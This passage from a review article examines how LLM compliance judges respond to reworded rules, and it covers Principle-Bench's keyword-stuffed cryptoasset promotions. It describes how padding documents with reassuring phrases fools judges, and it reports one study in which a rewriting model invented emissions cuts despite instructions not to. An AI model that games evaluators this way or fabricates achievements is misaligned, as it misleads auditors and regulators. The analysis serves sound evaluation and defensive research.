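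| Safe behaviour first | An agent acts appropriately if it verifies authorisation before sharing; otherwise it acts unsafely | No |

Three annotators checked whether the rewrites meant to be equivalent kept the original meaning. They compared the strength of the duty, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify what, the default verdict when in doubt, and how serious a risk has to be. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. 97% passed on the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

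A lawyer might still object to some of these rewrites. "Authorization" differs from "consent", since a law can authorise a hospital to share a record without the patient's consent. The version with the exception first also states that authorised sharing is acceptable, which the original clause does not state. It closely resembles the version with safe behaviour first, which Weng and colleagues class as a change of meaning because it could make doubtful cases more likely to be judged "safe". The annotators also found no change of meaning in 30% of the rewrites designed to change it. Some of those rewrites may have failed, but the annotators may also have missed small differences.

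### Subtracting rerun noise

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's output. At that setting, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It suggests that the likely causes are small rounding differences and the way providers batch requests. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found the same problem in leading models of the time, which sometimes gave different answers about which party should win a case. But in *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, the judge gave the same verdicts on 300 records in all three runs.

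Weng and colleagues therefore report an excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on an identical rerun

Each original prompt was run three times to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites, but it also changed 6.8% on identical reruns, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer verdicts after rewrites, about 4.3%, but almost none on reruns, so its difference was larger, at 3.6 points.

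The subtraction probably removes slightly too much for noisy judges, because the researchers' reference verdict for each record is the majority of the three runs, which is steadier than a single run. Suppose a judge calls a record unsafe 90% of the time however the rules are worded. Two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but a single run will disagree with a majority of three only 12% of the time. The excess would then be −6 points when it should be zero.

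### Small rewrites and large ones

The records came from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 of them and the other models judged 200 to 300. The researchers included GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, to see whether scale makes a difference. The last column shows a separate test on 200 records, in which they replaced a strict version of all the rules with a lenient one. Its figures include rerun noise.

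| Judge | Rerun noise | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception first | Equivalent rewrites, pooled | Weaker duty | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
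| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' main finding is that equivalent rewrites of a rule changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond rerun noise. That figure is for DeepSeek when the rewrite put the exception first. Their table has a higher figure, 10.4%, for Gemini when the rewrite changed the sentence structure. The DeepSeek result is more dependable because it stayed between 9% and 10% when the researchers repeated the experiment later, while Gemini's fell to about 2%.

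GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips (−0.8%). Because of the subtraction problem, there could still be a real effect of a percentage point or two, but the model clearly did better than most of the smaller judges.

After subtracting rerun noise, changing the rules from strict to lenient flipped between 4 and 50 times as many verdicts as equivalent rewrites did, depending on the judge. Of the 516 flips from this change across the five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges respond to real and meaningless changes in the rules with "comparable strength".

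However, the claim holds up well for small changes of meaning. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changed about as many of the smaller judges' verdicts as rewrites that kept the meaning, and it changed fewer of DeepSeek's. These judges responded when every rule became more lenient at once, but they hardly distinguished one weakened rule from a paraphrase, which is worrying for compliance work.

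The judges may also have responded too strongly to the lenient rules. Human annotators had labelled each ASSEBench record under a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for 50 of the 200 records in this test. The judges changed their verdicts on 64 to 141 records. On the 150 records where the human labels agreed, the four smaller judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. Some of those changes may have been correct, because the annotators' standards were worded differently from the judges' rules. Weng and colleagues set out to test whether changes were in proportion, but their score measures only the direction.

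### Exceptions and double negatives

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, found a similar weakness in models that judge counselling conversations. They wrote each requirement as a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice, …"), as a general rule followed by an exception, as a plain statement, and as a negated statement. Six inexpensive models gave different verdicts on equivalent versions in 11% to 15% of cases. These figures include rerun noise, which was low for most of the models.

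One requirement was for the counsellor to end with a summary. The negated Korean version was for the counsellor not to finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then returned "violated". A reviewer who checked only the model's facts would miss this error.

Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of Han and Kim's constructed test cases. As in Weng and colleagues' study, the stronger model was much less sensitive to wording. Han and Kim can't tell whether this was due to its size or its extra reasoning. They had no human labels, and Claude wrote all of the test materials.

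The placement of exceptions matters because compliance software often moves them. For example, the system described in the section on privacy policies, which turns laws into rules with one duty each, puts each exception in its own field. A developer who builds a judge on such rules should check that it gives the same verdicts with the original legal text.

### What the 31% means

Weng and colleagues call a flip "unreasonable" if it follows an equivalent rewrite and occurs on a clear case, meaning one where the strict and lenient human labels agree. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the four smaller judges and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol. The total includes flips after rewrites that changed the meaning and flips that are only rerun noise.

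Noise alone would produce this many unreasonable flips, even in a judge with no excess flips. Three of the five rewrites were equivalent, and two-thirds of the labelled records in the sample used for GPT-5.6-sol were clear. If its flips had nothing to do with wording and fell evenly across records and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, would count as unreasonable. The actual share was lower, at 31%, so it is no evidence that wording affected this judge, though it does show that the judge sometimes contradicts itself on clear cases. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict would help with that, but rewriting the rules would not.

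The share also distorts the paper's overall score, the Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × unreasonable share)

Negative excess rates and negative scores count as zero. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile", and all of its deduction comes from the 31%. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, the best of the five. But half of GPT-5.4-mini's labelled records were ambiguous, so pure noise would give it an unreasonable share of 30%, not 40%. That difference amounts to 0.15 points, nearly the whole gap between the two models. The formula would also give zero to a judge that flipped twice in a thousand verdicts if both flips were unreasonable.

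The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is a more useful figure. It ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% for the four smaller judges, and all four results were statistically significant. This is good evidence that wording affected their verdicts even in clear cases.

Some of these flips correct a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request. The judge calls the refusal unsafe on every run, but moving the exception changes the verdict to safe. Flip rates measure only consistency, so researchers need reference labels to tell which verdict is correct.

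### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have exaggerated how much wording matters. They gave seven language models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. Under a traditional scoring method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When an LLM judge instead compared the model's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005, so most of the apparent instability had come from the scoring method.

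This is a strong argument against many older findings, but it applies less to Weng and colleagues' results. Hua and colleagues reworded questions without changing the right answers and used an LLM judge to score the responses, whereas Weng and colleagues tested LLM judges themselves. Those judges could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves little room for a scoring program to misread a correct answer.

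Formatting errors can still inflate the figures. Gemini returned malformed output for 153 of its 735 equivalent rewrites. Excluding these gives the 7.6% excess flip rate in the table, while counting each as a flip would raise it to 26.6%. The higher rate is close to the kind of artefact Hua and colleagues warn about, and Weng and colleagues were right to report both rates.

Hua and colleagues' data also show that a model's average score can stay stable while its individual answers change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Such changes largely cancel out in a benchmark's average, but a company that fails because of how a requirement is worded isn't helped by an error in another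 company's favour.

### Judges that hardly use the rule

Consistent verdicts can also be a bad sign, because the model may be ignoring the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models compliance cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Deleting the rule changed about 5% of verdicts, reversing its duties 7%, and replacing it with a rule from another area 8%. The four general-purpose models were nonetheless about 90% accurate with the correct rule.

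Most of these cases were probably easy to decide without reading the rule. A description of a company hiding a data breach sounds like a violation whatever the regulation requires. Real audits are harder, because two standards may set different deadlines for the same notice. A model that relies on how a case sounds would do very well on a test that rewords the rule without changing its meaning, and still apply the wrong deadline in an audit.

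In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for judging medical answers. A small Qwen model changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. The verdicts in Weng and colleagues' study evidently depended more on the rules, but developers should run both kinds of test on any new judge.

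### Sixty-five verdicts

SaferAI's team scored each company's safety framework on 65 criteria. Suppose an LLM judge gives a pass or fail on each, and a company passes 40. If rewording the criteria without changing their meaning flips 9% of the verdicts, about six will change. If passes and fails flip at the same rate, about four passes become fails and two fails become passes, so the total drops only to 38 or 39, but the company's list of gaps to fix would gain four entries and lose two. If all six changes went against the company, its pass rate would fall from 62% to 52%.

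The next table applies each judge's measured rates, including rerun noise, to 65 verdicts.

| Judge | Identical rerun | Exception moved to the front | Strict rules replaced by lenient ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | under 1 | 5 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 9 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 | 4 | 38 |

These are only rough guides, because the judges assessed agents' behaviour, not documents. Scores on a scale would probably change more often than passes and fails. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges with reworded instructions, and also subtracted the variation that comes from rerunning the same instructions. On a five-point scale for how well a summary holds together, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points. When the five scores were merged into two categories, it reduced agreement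 by 7 percentage points. Most changes on the full scale were of one point.

An auditor can use this instability by running each requirement in several equivalent wordings and rereading the items whose verdicts change. The auditor should choose the wordings before seeing any verdicts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tested models on legal interpretation questions in nine phrasings, warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. A company that runs its own compliance checks has a motive to do this.

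The auditor also has to test the judge on the actual requirements. When Weng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second set of rules, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges to the highest, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku's fell to 0.5%. Results can also change over time because providers update their models. When the researchers later reran the original test with the same rules and records, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, which moved it from "unreliable" to "fragile".

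## Principle-Bench: documents padded with the right phrases

A company that expects an LLM judge to read its documents can add phrases that sound compliant without changing its practices. Website owners have long used this trick, called keyword stuffing, to rank higher in search results. Sarkar built the benchmark Principle-Bench partly to test whether it also works on software that judges compliance.

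### Two principles and 168 promotions

The texts are advertisements for cryptoassets, and the standards are two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). One, called the fair-promotion rule here, requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to "deliver good outcomes for retail customers". According to the law firm Collyer Bristow (2026), the duty has applied since July 2023 to products on sale.

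| Version | Texts | What is special about it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Written either to comply or not to comply |
| Paraphrased | 30 | Shares at most five content words with any of the benchmark's example sentences |
| Stuffed | 28 | Contains at least three example phrases that point to the wrong verdict |
| Borderline | 10 | Close to the line between compliant and non-compliant |

The paraphrased texts reword the promotion, not the rule, so they test something different from the rewrites in the previous section.

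An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the promotions from Sarkar's 22 summaries of public FCA material. Each prompt specified a target verdict, which became the reference label. Sarkar published the scoring criteria before labelling anything, which protects well against adjusting them to suit the results. But nobody else checked the labels, and the model that wrote the promotions was also the main LLM judge.

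### Scores from example sentences

Four of the six methods that Sarkar compares use the same formula. It divides each principle into four topics, such as fee fairness or the customer's capacity for loss, and each topic has examples of compliant and non-compliant wording. The score for one topic is

topic score = σ(average cosine with compliant examples − average cosine with non-compliant examples)

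where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A weighted average of the topic scores gives the text's raw score.

Suppose a promotion has an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the compliant examples and 0.52 with the non-compliant ones. The difference is 0.08, so the score is 0.52. If the averages were swapped, the score would be 0.48. Promotions about the same subject tend to resemble both sets of examples, so the scores cluster around 0.5. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, scores ranged only from 0.476 to 0.522.

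Three of the six methods use embeddings (MiniLM, BGE and mxbai). The fourth is a keyword matcher that counts wording from the examples. The fifth is the LLM judge, whose prompt includes all the examples. The sixth runs the keyword matcher first and uses the LLM judge only when the matcher's result is uncertain.

One advantage of the formula is that an auditor can delete an example, recalculate the score and see exactly how much that example contributed. A language model's explanation of its own verdict isn't guaranteed to show what determined it. With the keyword matcher, deleting the most influential example moved the score ten times as far as deleting a random one, and it reversed the verdict on 4% of texts. However, being able to trace the formula's verdicts is of little use if they are no better than guesses.

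### From scores to probabilities

To check a judge's calibration, researchers sort its predictions into groups, or bins, and compare the average predicted probability in each bin with the share that turned out to be right, as *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × |average predicted probability − actual share compliant|

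Suppose a judge gives each of 60 promotions a 90% chance of complying, and 45 (75%) comply. It gives each of another 40 a 20% chance, and 8 (20%) comply. The first gap is 15 points and the second is zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

Platt scaling, which researchers first developed for an older kind of classifier, corrects such gaps with two numbers fitted to labelled examples:

calibrated probability = σ(a × raw score + b)

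The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Sarkar fitted both on 20 of the original promotions. This reduced the LLM judge's ECE, which had been between 0.22 and 0.27, to 0.10 on the Consumer Duty and 0.04 on the fair-promotion rule.

Platt scaling was a sensible choice for such a small sample. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several ways of calibrating LLM judges and found it the most dependable default, because more flexible methods tended to overfit the examples. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, but it still went wrong for MiniLM, where the fitted slope was about −773. A rise of only 0.006 in a text's raw score could therefore cut its estimated chance of complying from 91% to 9%. Sarkar recognised this fit as degenerate and built the two-stage system on the keyword matcher instead.

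A judge can also have a low ECE without being accurate. BGE's verdicts on the Consumer Duty were no better than chance, but its ECE was 0.109, close to the LLM judge's 0.096. A program that gave every text a 50% chance of being compliant would have an ECE of zero on a set where half the texts were compliant.

### What happened to the stuffed texts

The table shows accuracy on the original and stuffed promotions, where Sarkar states it in the text.

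| Method | Consumer Duty, original | Consumer Duty, stuffed | Fair promotion, original | Fair promotion, stuffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | 0.54 | – | 0.52 | 0 |
| Embedding methods | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | – |
| LLM judge | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Two-stage system | 0.67 | – | 0.94 | 0 |

The LLM judge was the best method on the original texts for both principles. On stuffed texts, its accuracy fell by 47 points for the Consumer Duty but only 4 for the fair-promotion rule.

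Sarkar attributes the difference to the kind of phrase inserted. The compliant examples for the Consumer Duty are short statements of fact, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", and the judge gave them too much credit. The examples for the fair-promotion rule are general claims, such as that a promotion "presents a fair picture". A judge can check such a claim against the rest of the promotion, but it can't look up a client's finances.

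This is plausible, but two principles are too few to confirm it, especially because the judge was already much better at applying the fair-promotion rule. A direct test would insert both kinds of phrase into promotions for both principles.

The padding also came from the examples in the judge's prompt. A company that hadn't seen them would have to guess which phrases the judge rewards, and might do worse. That is a reason to keep the examples secret, but Sarkar wants them public so that firms and regulators can challenge them.

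### A judge that was already lenient

The stuffed set has 28 texts. The reported accuracies are consistent with the judge getting 4 of 15 right for the Consumer Duty and 12 of 13 right for the fair-promotion rule. The 95% intervals for accuracy are about 0.11 to 0.52 for the Consumer Duty and 0.67 to 0.99 for the fair-promotion rule. Even with so few texts, the judge clearly did worse on the stuffed Consumer Duty promotions than on the other stuffed texts.

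It is less clear that the padding was the cause. On the original Consumer Duty texts, the judge scored 0.74 for accuracy and 0.80 for F1. If F1 treats passes as the positive class, these figures imply that in every 100 texts the judge correctly passed 52, correctly failed 22 and got 26 wrong. Only about half of the texts were compliant, so nearly all the errors must be false passes. The judge therefore caught only about 46% of the non-compliant promotions (22 of 48) even without padding.

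Sarkar describes the stuffed texts for this principle as non-compliant promotions with compliant phrases added. If all 15 were like this, the 27% should be compared with 46%, not 74%. The 46% comes from about 20 texts and the 27% from 15, so chance alone could explain the gap between them. Much of the apparent drop from 74% to 27% would then be ordinary leniency bias, which several models also showed on AIReg-Bench.

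However, the judge ranked the original texts very well. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random compliant text above a random non-compliant one, was 0.98, so a stricter cut-off should have raised its accuracy above 90%. Sarkar has released the judge's raw responses, which anyone could use to check whether this would also have caught the stuffed texts.

The labels are also questionable. Adding a phrase never changes a text's label, but a statement that the client can absorb a total loss is relevant to whether the product suits that client. If the statement is true, the promotion may be less harmful than its label implies. A judge that reads only the promotion cannot check whether it is true.

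### Are the embedding methods robust?

Sarkar calls the embedding methods the most robust on the stuffed Consumer Duty texts, because they were right on 67% of them. On the original texts, all three methods had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 for both principles. A program that passed every text would get the same scores on a set in which half the texts were compliant. Padding wouldn't change that program's verdicts, because they don't depend on the text.

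If the embedding methods also passed every stuffed text, an accuracy of 0.67 would mean that 10 of the 15 were compliant, which conflicts with their description as non-compliant. But the paper's appendix describes the added phrases as "opposite-polarity", which could include non-compliant phrases added to compliant promotions. The paper doesn't give the mix of compliant and non-compliant texts, which matters a good deal.

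| | If all 15 texts were non-compliant | If 10 were compliant and 5 were not |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM judge's 11 errors | 11 false passes | At least 6 compliant texts wrongly failed |
| The embedding methods' 10 right answers | They caught 10 non-compliant texts | They may have passed everything |

If the set included both compliant and non-compliant promotions, more than half of the judge's errors were compliant promotions that it wrongly failed, and the padding made it too strict more often than too lenient.

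The embedding methods' rankings give little reason to trust them in either case. Two of the three had an AUC of 0.20 or less on the fair-promotion rule, so they usually scored non-compliant promotions higher than compliant ones.

### Two judges who disagree

The same model wrote and judged the promotions, so Sarkar ran a second judge, kimi-k2.6, from a different model family. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.85 on the original fair-promotion texts, 0.49 on the original Consumer Duty texts and 0.16 on the stuffed Consumer Duty texts. Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model, not the benchmark.

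Low agreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, though. Suppose that all 15 stuffed texts were non-compliant and the first judge failed 4 of them. If the second judge failed those 4 and 8 others, it would be right on 12 of the 15, and kappa would be 0.17. If it failed only 2, one of which the first judge also failed, it would be right on only 2, and kappa would be 0.19. Both values are close to the reported one, so the padding may have misled the second judge only rarely, or more often than it misled the first.

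A flaw in the benchmark could also lower agreement. If the added phrases made it unclear whether a promotion complied, two competent judges might well disagree. The second judge's accuracy would be more informative than kappa, and independent human labels would be better still.

### A search-engine test with a better control

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested keyword stuffing on a simpler question, whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They took passages that both a human assessor and the model had judged irrelevant, inserted the words of the query, and asked the model again. Since the model had rejected every passage before the change, leniency toward the original passages can't explain the new errors.

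Most of the nine models Alaofi and colleagues tested were fooled to some extent, usually into rating the passage slightly relevant. In another test, they inserted queries into strings of random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these strings "perfectly relevant". Prompts that asked for an explanation or set out steps reduced such errors, and the newer GPT-4o made few of them.

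The models that agreed best with human assessors also tended to be harder to fool, but there were exceptions. The simplest prompt did well on agreement but was much more vulnerable to padding than the others. A developer who chose a prompt by its kappa could therefore pick one that is easy to game.

These results are better evidence than Principle-Bench that padding itself changes a model's verdict. But they come from 2024 models judging relevance, not whether a policy meets a standard, so they don't show how often a current judge would pass a padded policy.

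### When the first stage never asks

Two-stage systems are meant to save money by having a cheap program decide the easy cases and pass the uncertain ones to a better judge or a person. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out that this depends on calibrated confidence, since the program has to identify the uncertain cases.

In Sarkar's system, the LLM judge evaluates a promotion only if the keyword matcher scores it between 0.4 and 0.6. The matcher inevitably got every stuffed fair-promotion text wrong, because the added phrases were the ones it counts. Those phrases also pushed its scores out of this uncertain range, so the system never used the LLM judge, which got 92% of these texts right on its own. The system's accuracy on them was therefore zero.

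Calibrating the matcher on ordinary texts can't prevent this. High confidence may be justified when an honest promotion contains many compliant phrases, but padding a promotion breaks the link between those phrases and compliance, so the matcher is most confident about the promotions it judges worst.

The savings were also small, because the system still referred 89% of the original texts to the LLM judge. Its accuracy across the two principles was 80%, compared with 85% for the judge alone. A safer design would let the first stage fail a text or refer it to the judge, but never pass it. A firm could also send the judge a random sample of the texts that the first stage decides with confidence.

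### Looking compliant

Sarkar calls the stuffed promotions "compliance theatre", and it can mislead people too. In its summary of a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it, and they responded with policies, grievance procedures and evaluation systems.

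*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that these structures became symbols of compliance and influenced how judges understood the law. Edelman's *Working law* argues that this is one reason discrimination persists even though nearly every US company now has a policy against it. A human judge who treats the existence of a grievance procedure as proof of fair treatment makes much the same mistake as a model that accepts a reassuring sentence.

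An employer's grievance procedure exists even if it achieves little, so a document that describes it is accurate. A careful reader might find nothing wrong, and only the employer's record of handling complaints would reveal the problem. But some of the padding in Principle-Bench should conflict with the text around it.

According to *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), Bingler and colleagues trained language models to detect "cheap talk" in large companies' climate disclosures and found that companies with more of it had faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) explains that their index is based on how specific a company's claims are. A compliance judge could use a similar measure to catch vague promises, but the measure would not catch a false statement as specific as the one about a client absorbing a total loss.

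Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, tested an LLM judge on 100 European companies' real answers to questions about their emissions targets. None of the companies was on the "A-List" of climate leaders compiled by CDP, which collects the answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to sound greener, then scored them from 1 to 5. The last column shows how far the scores were from those of A-List companies, where 0 would mean no difference.

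| Version of the answer | Average score | Distance from A-List scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 0.17 |
| Same facts, same length | 3.20 | 0.11 |
| Same facts, any length | 3.52 | 0.03 |
| No limits | 3.59 | 0.02 |

Chuang and colleagues call the judge "quite robust" because the first kind of rewrite raised scores by only 0.24 points. That was still about a third of the gap with the A-List, and the longer rewrites closed most of it. Comparing answers in pairs worked better. The gap under that method fell from 0.24 to 0.18, 0.11 and 0.08, so some of it remained even for rewrites with no limits.

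Part of the increase came from false claims that no judge could detect from the answer alone. The rewriting model sometimes invented achievements, such as a cut in emissions that the company had never reported, even when instructed not to. Chuang and colleagues had no expert labels to separate invented facts from better wording, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed.

### Asking for quotations

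One defence is to make the judge quote the passage that supports each verdict. The system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this. It turns a scoring guide into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to cite evidence for each item, and uses a program to check the citations against the text. It then calibrates the scores against human scores.

When Hong and colleagues removed the evidence step, agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) fell on all four datasets, from 0.71 to 0.68 on one set of essays and by at most 0.05 on the others. These drops are about as large as the uncertainty in the results. The texts were essays, summaries and short descriptions, and none had been padded.

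Requiring a judge to quote its evidence would stop it from inventing support, but the check would still accept a stuffed phrase, because the phrase really is in the document. The main benefit is that a reviewer can see which sentences each pass depends on and ask the company for proof. This fits the FCA's approach, since Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2026) says the regulator expects firms to "demonstrate compliance, not just assert it". A judge could also be required to quote the strongest passage *against* compliance before passing a document, though nobody seems to have tested this on padded text.

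### Checking for contradictions

Padding often conflicts with something else in the document, so a separate check for contradictions might catch it. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in 50 invented legal documents and tested ways to find them. The best method combined GPT-4o with a smaller model trained to recognise contradictory sentences. Its precision and recall were both 89.5% for contradictions within a single document, but fell to 66% and 76.5% for contradictions across two documents. Human reviewers noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases, so such a tool could be useful.

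These scores are for pairs of sentences that the software had already selected or the researchers had planted. Searching whole documents is harder. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of prompting a model on 891 documents, about half of which contained a contradiction. No method was clearly best at identifying the documents with contradictions, but the model got better at locating the contradictory sentences when it searched again without the ones it had already flagged and then rechecked its list. False alarms are a particular problem when most documents are consistent. Suppose 10 of 100 policies contain a contradiction, and a check catches 8 of them but also flags 20% of the other 90. Of the 26 policies it flags, 18 would be false alarms.

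Naturally occurring contradictions may be even harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on cancer research papers in which a human reader had found 13 contradictions. No model found more than one of the 13, although GPT-5 found five others that the reader had missed. Several models also reported contradictions that didn't exist.

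On this evidence, a contradiction check can point a reviewer to suspicious passages, but it shouldn't be the only reason to fail a policy. It also can't catch an added phrase about something the rest of the document doesn't mention.

### Testing with padded documents

Developers can also attack their own judge and use the results to repair its instructions. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which saw neither the score nor the strategy, decided which high-scoring answers were exploits. The researchers then used the failures to edit the criteria, for example by stating what a judge should not reward or by capping the score.

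The edits helped, but 36.0% of attacks still succeeded, down from 46.4%. Agreement between judges barely changed. Roy and colleagues also found that the set of criteria on which judges agreed most wasn't the hardest to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repeats the cycle, attacking each repaired set of criteria in the next round.

None of these tests used company policies, but the approach should transfer to them. A developer could start, as Alaofi and colleagues did, with documents that the judge already fails, pad them, and count how many then pass. About 75 documents would be enough to measure a rate near 27% to within ten percentage points. The developer should keep the test documents separate from those used to repair the instructions, because the repaired instructions may work on familiar padding but not on new kinds. The test also needs compliant documents that contain the same phrases,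 since a judge that fails every policy with reassuring language would never pass a padded document but would be useless for an audit.
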